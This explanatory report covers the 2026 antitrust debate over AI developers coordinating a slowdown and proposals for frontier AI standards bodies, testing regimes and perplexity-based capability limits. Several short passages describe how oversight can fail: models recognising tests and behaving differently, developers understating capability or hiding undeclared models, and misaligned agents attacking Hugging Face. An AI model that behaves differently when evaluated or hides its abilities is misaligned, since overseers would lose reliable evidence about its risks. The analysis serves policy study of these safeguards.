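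The officials who would have to grant or support a waiver were unenthusiastic. Ferguson said on the day of Lehane's announcement that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry, and that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, cited the 2014 statement on cyber threats and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

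Two leading enforcers from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety and security did not need an exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. According to Mondaq, he distinguished sharing information about threats from cartel-like conduct. Officials of both parties agree, which suggests that the distinction will outlast a change of government, though their remarks do not bind a court.

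Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or a business review letter. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought developers had already shown they could not be relied on to prevent harm, and preferred regulation before release. The Chamber is a business lobby and printed the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how many experts hold each view. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is harsher and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

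Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. If the leading companies could agree on a safe pace, they might choose one that suited their own products, and smaller rivals would have to accept it or look reckless. But his objection applies much more to a general exemption than to a waiver for specific conversations with a government lawyer present. It also does not help a company that wants to know today which conversations are lawful.

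### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers who had paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying subscribers throughout the United States. They want a jury trial, triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

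The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for improvement, so if four rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than they would under competition, each customer gets less for the same fee. As an illustration, suppose a subscription costs 240 dollars a year and the slowdown makes it worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber loses 12 dollars, and the companies would owe three times that, or 36 dollars. With 10 million subscribers, that comes to 360 million dollars for each year. The plaintiffs would also have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which would be difficult.

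The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. They say that any company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is very close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement to slow down, the argument gives them a strong answer to any defence based on good intentions.

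Proving the agreement may be harder. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies of Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as acceptances. They also trace the plan to July, when, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), senior staff at several developers signed a statement that competition was too intense for one company to slow down alone.

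Altman's post shows why this evidence is weak. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but promised only to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He did not name a model that OpenAI would delay or a rate at which it would slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since companies in the same market often behave alike without one. The defendants could argue that they only shared an opinion in public.

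They could also point to their later conduct. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still releasing new models rapidly in November, which suggests there was no effective agreement to slow down. Anthropic's pause in general releases from 30 November may help the plaintiffs somewhat, but Anthropic announced it as its own decision, and the plaintiffs accept that a company may pause on its own.

The plaintiffs also cite the dispute over the waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and that Altman's reply shows they intended to go ahead anyway. This seems like weak proof of an agreement, because a careful company may ask for legal certainty about talks it has not yet held. But if plaintiffs can use such a request against a developer, its lawyers may advise it not to ask in public, and regulators would then learn less about what developers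 want to do.

The plaintiffs call joint pacing a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware). They assume that a company will take enough care if it alone is responsible. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race gives reason to doubt that assumption when rivals are close together, but a judge has to apply the Sherman Act rather than a theory of AI risk.

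The best-reported defence so far is procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and argued that its users had to take their disputes to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. The plaintiffs opposed both arguments on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The ruling keeps the four companies together as defendants but does not settle whether they made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

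In early December the lawsuit was still a proposed class action, and there appeared to be no decision on its merits. If the judge dismisses it for lack of an agreement, developers will learn that they can publicly praise each other's safety proposals, but they will learn little about which agreements they may sign. They would learn much more from a decision on which legal standard applies to a joint slowdown, but that would probably take years.

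### Does the White House Accord give cover?

Eleven days after the plaintiffs sued, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The accord includes a clause on regular meetings, so one could read it as the permission Amodei had asked for. It seems unfair to punish competitors for meeting about safety if the President invited them to.

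This reading has little support in law. Congress can exempt conduct from the Sherman Act, but the executive branch cannot do so merely by approving of it. Similarly, according to Mondaq, the FTC can explain how it understands an existing exemption but cannot create a new one. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to keep prices from falling argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity.

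A company that delays a model because the law requires it has a good defence. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that delays a model after one of its meetings has still chosen to do so. The Accord also cannot excuse anything the companies may have agreed before they signed it, which is the subject of the subscribers' lawsuit.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as a subject for further study, lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence. Companies acting under such an agreement have a special defence against antitrust claims. The Accord would give its signatories this protection only if the government also followed the Act's procedure, and the government would first have to explain why slower or safer AI development serves national defence.

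The meeting clause may still help in practice. The Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for attending meetings that the President had endorsed, and a plaintiff cannot prove a conspiracy just by showing that competitors met. The companies could reduce the remaining risk by keeping to a written agenda of technical safety topics and having antitrust lawyers attend. But if executives used a meeting to agree on when to release their next models, state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and the minutes would give them the internal evidence that the subscribers' complaint lacks.

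## Who sets common safety rules, and can developers agree to limits?

As of early December 2026, no common body was setting binding safety rules for American frontier developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to create their own standards body. Leaders of several companies had said that development should slow down, but they had not publicly agreed on any specific limit.

### Hassabis's proposal

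A developer can take part in joint research and then ignore the results. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter arrangement in which an American standards body would test the most capable models before release. He made the proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would then check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

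Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. The body would design its first tests with the developers, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

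The industry would provide most of the proposed watchdog's funding. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of companies, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped the watchdog could start work before the end of the year.

Hassabis's rivals were receptive to his proposal. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who thought it better than direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that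 could restrict access to dangerous ones. Amodei preferred a public agency like the one that regulates aviation.

The companies also had a practical reason to want fixed rules, since a 30-day review is much easier to plan around than an order that may arrive at any time. That summer the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

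### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At first the Trump administration seemed likely to create such a body. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to oversee it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

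Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile begun discussing a standards body of their own. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which continued regardless of what the administration did. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they began before Amodei's September essay on slowing down. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

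The White House told the three companies to agree on industry standards before it would do more. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the developers had no consensus and that Congress knew less about the subject than they did. The federal government was therefore waiting for the companies to agree, although they had originally wanted it to take part.

On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies had a tentative name for their organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four tasks:

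- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third task could matter more than it seems, because developers have published many safety commitments in their own words and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept them. A common definition of a term such as "adequate testing before release" would make it easier to compare companies and harder for a company to reinterpret its promises under pressure.

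The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add tests of their own, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. CAISI had also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

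A private body might be more stable than CAISI, but it would depend on the companies it judged, so its choice of leaders is important. The group discussed several former officials, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. It also discussed the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

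Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He knows the subject unusually well, but a competitor might reasonably object if an OpenAI board member helped decide which tests its models had to pass.

Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover their models if those became capable enough. The Authority would set the capability threshold, so its three founders would have a large say in which competitors had to follow the rules.

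In early December there appeared to be no reliable report that the founders had launched the Authority, which they hoped to do by early 2027. Almost everything known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so details such as the name and the candidates may well change. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern.

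### How it compares with FINRA

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. A government agency, the SEC, oversees it. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
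|---|---|---|---|
| Legal backing | Federal law lets the SEC delegate powers to it and supervise it | Federal oversight, with compulsory tests later | No government oversight |
| Power to punish | Can fine member firms and expel them | A frontier model that failed a compulsory test could not enter the US market | Not yet announced |
| Independence | The firms it regulates pay for it | Industry would pay most of the costs, but independent experts would hold most board seats | Three developers are designing it and choosing its leaders |

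Most importantly, the Standards Authority would lack FINRA's legal backing. A brokerage firm that FINRA expels can lose much of its business, but a developer that left the Authority could go on selling its models. The Authority could fine a member only if the member had agreed to fines by contract, and a company that expected a large fine might resign. Rivals that used such a contract to block each other's products would also run a serious antitrust risk.

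FINRA's record suggests that legal powers are not enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify, but FINRA labelled none. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it used public records that others can check.

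Bennett's criticism is easy to apply to AI. Suppose proper testing would delay a model by a week and cost its developer $100 million in sales. If a standards body catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $400 million before the developer saves money by testing. A smaller fine could work if customers abandoned companies that broke the rules, but then the publicity would deter developers more than the fine.

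The comparison is also limited because tests of AI models are much less certain than financial checks. A financial regulator can examine a firm's accounts and see whether client money is missing, but AI developers themselves often cannot say whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. An AI standards body would have to improve the tests while using them to judge its members.

### Stopping after a failed test

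A standard normally sets rules for developers while they continue to work, but Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme also specifies when they must stop.

Suppose evaluators find that developer A's new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A and its competitors stop work on this and similar models while investigators try to trace the ability's source. The investigators may discover that it depends on a small set of scientific papers in the training data. The developers can then remove the papers or add safeguards, and repeat the tests before they resume work.

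A joint pause changes the incentives for reporting a failure. If developer A has to stop alone, its competitors gain ground, so A has a reason to avoid finding or reporting the problem. That reason is weaker if everyone stops, because A keeps roughly the same position. But a competitor that was about to release a model loses more from the pause than others do, and it will be tempted to argue that its model isn't similar to A's. The developers would therefore need to define "similar" before anyone fails a test.

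False alarms would be disruptive because each one would stop several companies. If five developers each tested ten models a year, and the test wrongly failed 1 per cent of safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 39 per cent. Requiring a model to fail two independent tests before a pause would reduce this to about 0.5 per cent. But if each test caught 90 per cent of dangerous models, only 81 per cent would fail both, so the share that gets through would nearly double, from 10 to 19 per cent.

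One compromise is for developers to pause briefly when a model first fails a safety test, and to extend the pause only if a second evaluator confirms the result. A false alarm then delays them by a few days, but they do not carry on with a possibly dangerous model while they wait. This still covers only dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently.

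### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the development of its most capable models so that safety work can keep up, even if no model has failed a test. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, the danger of large groups of misaligned agents, and the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

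Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his plan in three parts. Each depends on more parties than the one before:

| Part of the plan | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get permanent access to a developer, so that they can verify its safety measures | One developer |
| Frontier developers coordinate on common safety standards | Competing developers |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other | Rival states |

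Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to carry out the first part may make the second easier. A developer has more reason to accept a common limit if independent evaluators inside competing companies can confirm that those companies are respecting it. The evaluators could report whether a company has complied without passing its technical secrets to the others.

The third part answers the common objection that a slowdown in the United States would only let others catch up. A standards body could solve some of this problem without a treaty. If every frontier model had to pass its tests before release in the United States, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply. Other countries might also rely on the body's decisions, as many do on the American drug regulator's. But Kahn points out that the requirement would not affect a model that a government built for its own military,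 because that government would not need American customers.

Amodei's call was easy for his rivals to endorse because it did not specify a pace. A company could improve its models 10 per cent more slowly than it had intended, or stop for a year, and in either case claim to be doing what he asked. Competitors need something to measure if they want to know whether the others are slowing down.

### A limit based on perplexity

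On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, which might accelerate capabilities more than monitoring.

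Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N for the last of N tokens, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a product of 0.16 and a perplexity of about 1.58. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

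Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. If developers agreed on a minimum of 2.0 for this passage, they could build the first model but not the second. A real limit would use a very large collection of text.

The proposal has some technical advantages. A limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers learn to train better models with the same hardware, but perplexity reflects improvements from any source. Perplexity also tends to fall fairly smoothly during training, so a company can often estimate from smaller models when a larger one will reach the limit. It would probably also be harder for a model to hide its ability in a perplexity test than in a simulated conversation, because evaluators read its probabilities directly instead of judging its behaviour.

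### What a perplexity limit could miss

A model can become more capable in practice without predicting ordinary text any better. Reinforcement learning can teach it to solve long programming problems after its initial training on text, and more computing power during use lets it work through more intermediate steps. Developers can also give a model new tools or run many copies together. The underlying model's perplexity score, which measures how well it predicts text, would have been a poor guide to what the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do as a group. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover these gains.

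A limit based on average performance can also miss a dangerous improvement, because a developer could make a model much better at virology while barely moving towards the limit. Suppose that 1 per cent of the test text is about viruses, and a model has an overall perplexity of 6.00. If a new version gives the correct tokens in that part twice the probability on average but is otherwise unchanged, its overall perplexity falls only to 5.96. Separate limits for the most dangerous subjects would catch this, but a very large virology test might itself be risky to share.

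Even an honest comparison of two companies' models by perplexity can mislead, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, e⁻²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first model's perplexity is e², or 7.4, and the second's is e^2.5, or 12.2. The second appears much less capable, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring the average uncertainty per character would remove this difference.

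Every developer must also be tested on the same text, whereas companies currently calculate such scores on their own data. A cap would give developers an incentive to understate their models' abilities, which they could do by submitting a weaker version or leaving out training data that resembles the test. Further training with human feedback can also worsen a model's predictions of ordinary text while making it more useful.

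Outside evaluators could reduce these problems by running the test themselves. They would need the base model, before any training with human feedback, and a secret set of recent text that no developer had trained on. They could test copies saved at regular intervals during training, so that a company would have to stop when it reached the limit instead of reporting afterwards that it had passed it. They would also need records of the company's computing power to check that it was not training a second model elsewhere.

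OpenAI has promised some evaluators access to training data and intermediate versions of its models, so such checks are plausible. But verifying the agreement would require every developer that signed it to give similar access. An undeclared model would be the hardest violation to detect, since evaluators can only test models they know about.

Pachocki wanted an industry standard to define the initial limit and the safety milestone that would allow developers to exceed it. He did not say what that limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. Unless the milestone was firm, developers could declare monitoring good enough as soon as the limit became inconvenient, but a milestone that researchers could not reach would make a temporary limit permanent. OpenAI had reported in September that its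 newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so progress towards the milestone was far from certain.

Altman supported the idea and said OpenAI was already being open about its progress in training base models. He also wanted developers to agree, by the time such models are first used, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the argument that each is safe. OpenAI had its own reasons to appear cautious. California had sued it the week before, according to Asianet Newsable, alleging that it knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. A common limit might also suit a company that expected to gain more from reinforcement learning than from better base models. Neither point shows that Pachocki was insincere, but competitors would want to check which of them a particular limit would restrict first.

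### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while developers were discussing limits, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a more modest agreement with President Trump. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. CNA gives the following milestones from a White House statement:

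| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

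These dates make the Accord more useful, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. The controls on unexpected access also address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Each company chooses its own, and an auditor that finds many faults may not be hired again. The planned Standards Authority could help by certifying auditors, but the companies had to hire theirs before the Authority was likely to exist.

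The reported milestones also concern each company's internal standards and do not include a common limit. Six companies could meet them on time and still use different tests, tolerate different levels of risk and develop more capable models as quickly as before. This probably explains why Meta could sign even though Zuckerberg opposed coordination across the industry. Altman noted that the signatories had also agreed to establish standards and best practices, and he thought a discussion of perplexity could contribute to this.

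### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Zuckerberg thought common rules were unnecessary because developers already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Politico reported, according to Scripps News, that he had advised Trump against a standards body in a phone call that summer. Hassabis said developers were in an intense commercial and geopolitical race that was outpacing their understanding of the technology. Economic models of such races generally support his view when the competitors are close together, although a company that expects to be blamed for an accident will take some care voluntarily.

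In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called for urgent progress in safety, alignment and security. Wang's view is compatible with Zuckerberg's if each company sets its own constraints, but it makes the case for relying on commercial incentives alone look weaker.

Another worry was that the three leading developers could write rules that cost them little but keep new companies out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused them of forming a cartel, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had a similar suspicion.

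This might happen without any bad intentions, because of the cost of testing. Suppose each frontier model needs 20 million dollars' worth of tests and paperwork. Anthropic, with estimated annualised revenue of 81 billion dollars, would spend about 0.025 per cent of its yearly revenue on each model. A company with revenue of 200 million dollars would spend 10 per cent to meet the same rule, a share about four hundred times as large.

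Hassabis proposed exempting every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this sidesteps the accusation that large companies want regulation to hold back small ones. It does so only partly, because a start-up would become subject to the rules once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders. The start-up might then have far less revenue than they do, so the body's fees could burden it more unless they were based on income.

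The exemption also creates a safety problem. Hassabis wanted the body to update its benchmarks regularly as models improved. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model as capable as today's best could be exempt in a year or two, even though it could still help with a cyberattack just as well. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could be available in open-source models beyond any government's control. A fixed threshold would cover those models, but as the technology spreads it would also cover more of the small developers the exemption is meant to spare.

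In mid-September Altman named two outcomes to avoid, losing control of AI and letting someone monopolise it, according to a headline in 华尔街见闻, the Chinese outlet that also carried 李's summary. The charge of entrenchment would be easier to answer if open-source developers and companies like Cohere could vote on the thresholds. Hassabis proposed putting open-source representatives on his board, but the three companies had not published a similar plan for theirs.

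### Is self-regulation enough?

Other critics thought the developers' plans were too weak. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero understood the practical argument for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding rules. The nonprofit groups that sued the developers in November wanted development to stop altogether.

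The developers largely agreed that voluntary rules should be only a first step. Hassabis wanted compulsory tests as soon as the methods were reliable, and Amodei wanted an agency that could block unsafe models. Their answer to Bengio is therefore mainly about timing. But a voluntary body can delay legislation if politicians come to believe that the industry has the problem under control. Neither Hassabis's essay nor the reported plans for the Authority set a date for moving from voluntary to compulsory rules.

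Governments had started to prepare binding rules of their own. In November Australia announced that it would require frontier developers to accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of which models would be covered.

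*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in the US Congress by early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

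The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki proposed. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI require developers to set and keep limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they use to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A developer could accept such a limit without relying on its competitors' promises or taking on the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

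One Republican, Celeste Maloy, and two Democrats support the draft, so its chances are uncertain. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, those measures would not have applied until the middle of 2028, well after Pachocki expects AI to start contributing fundamental advances to its own training.
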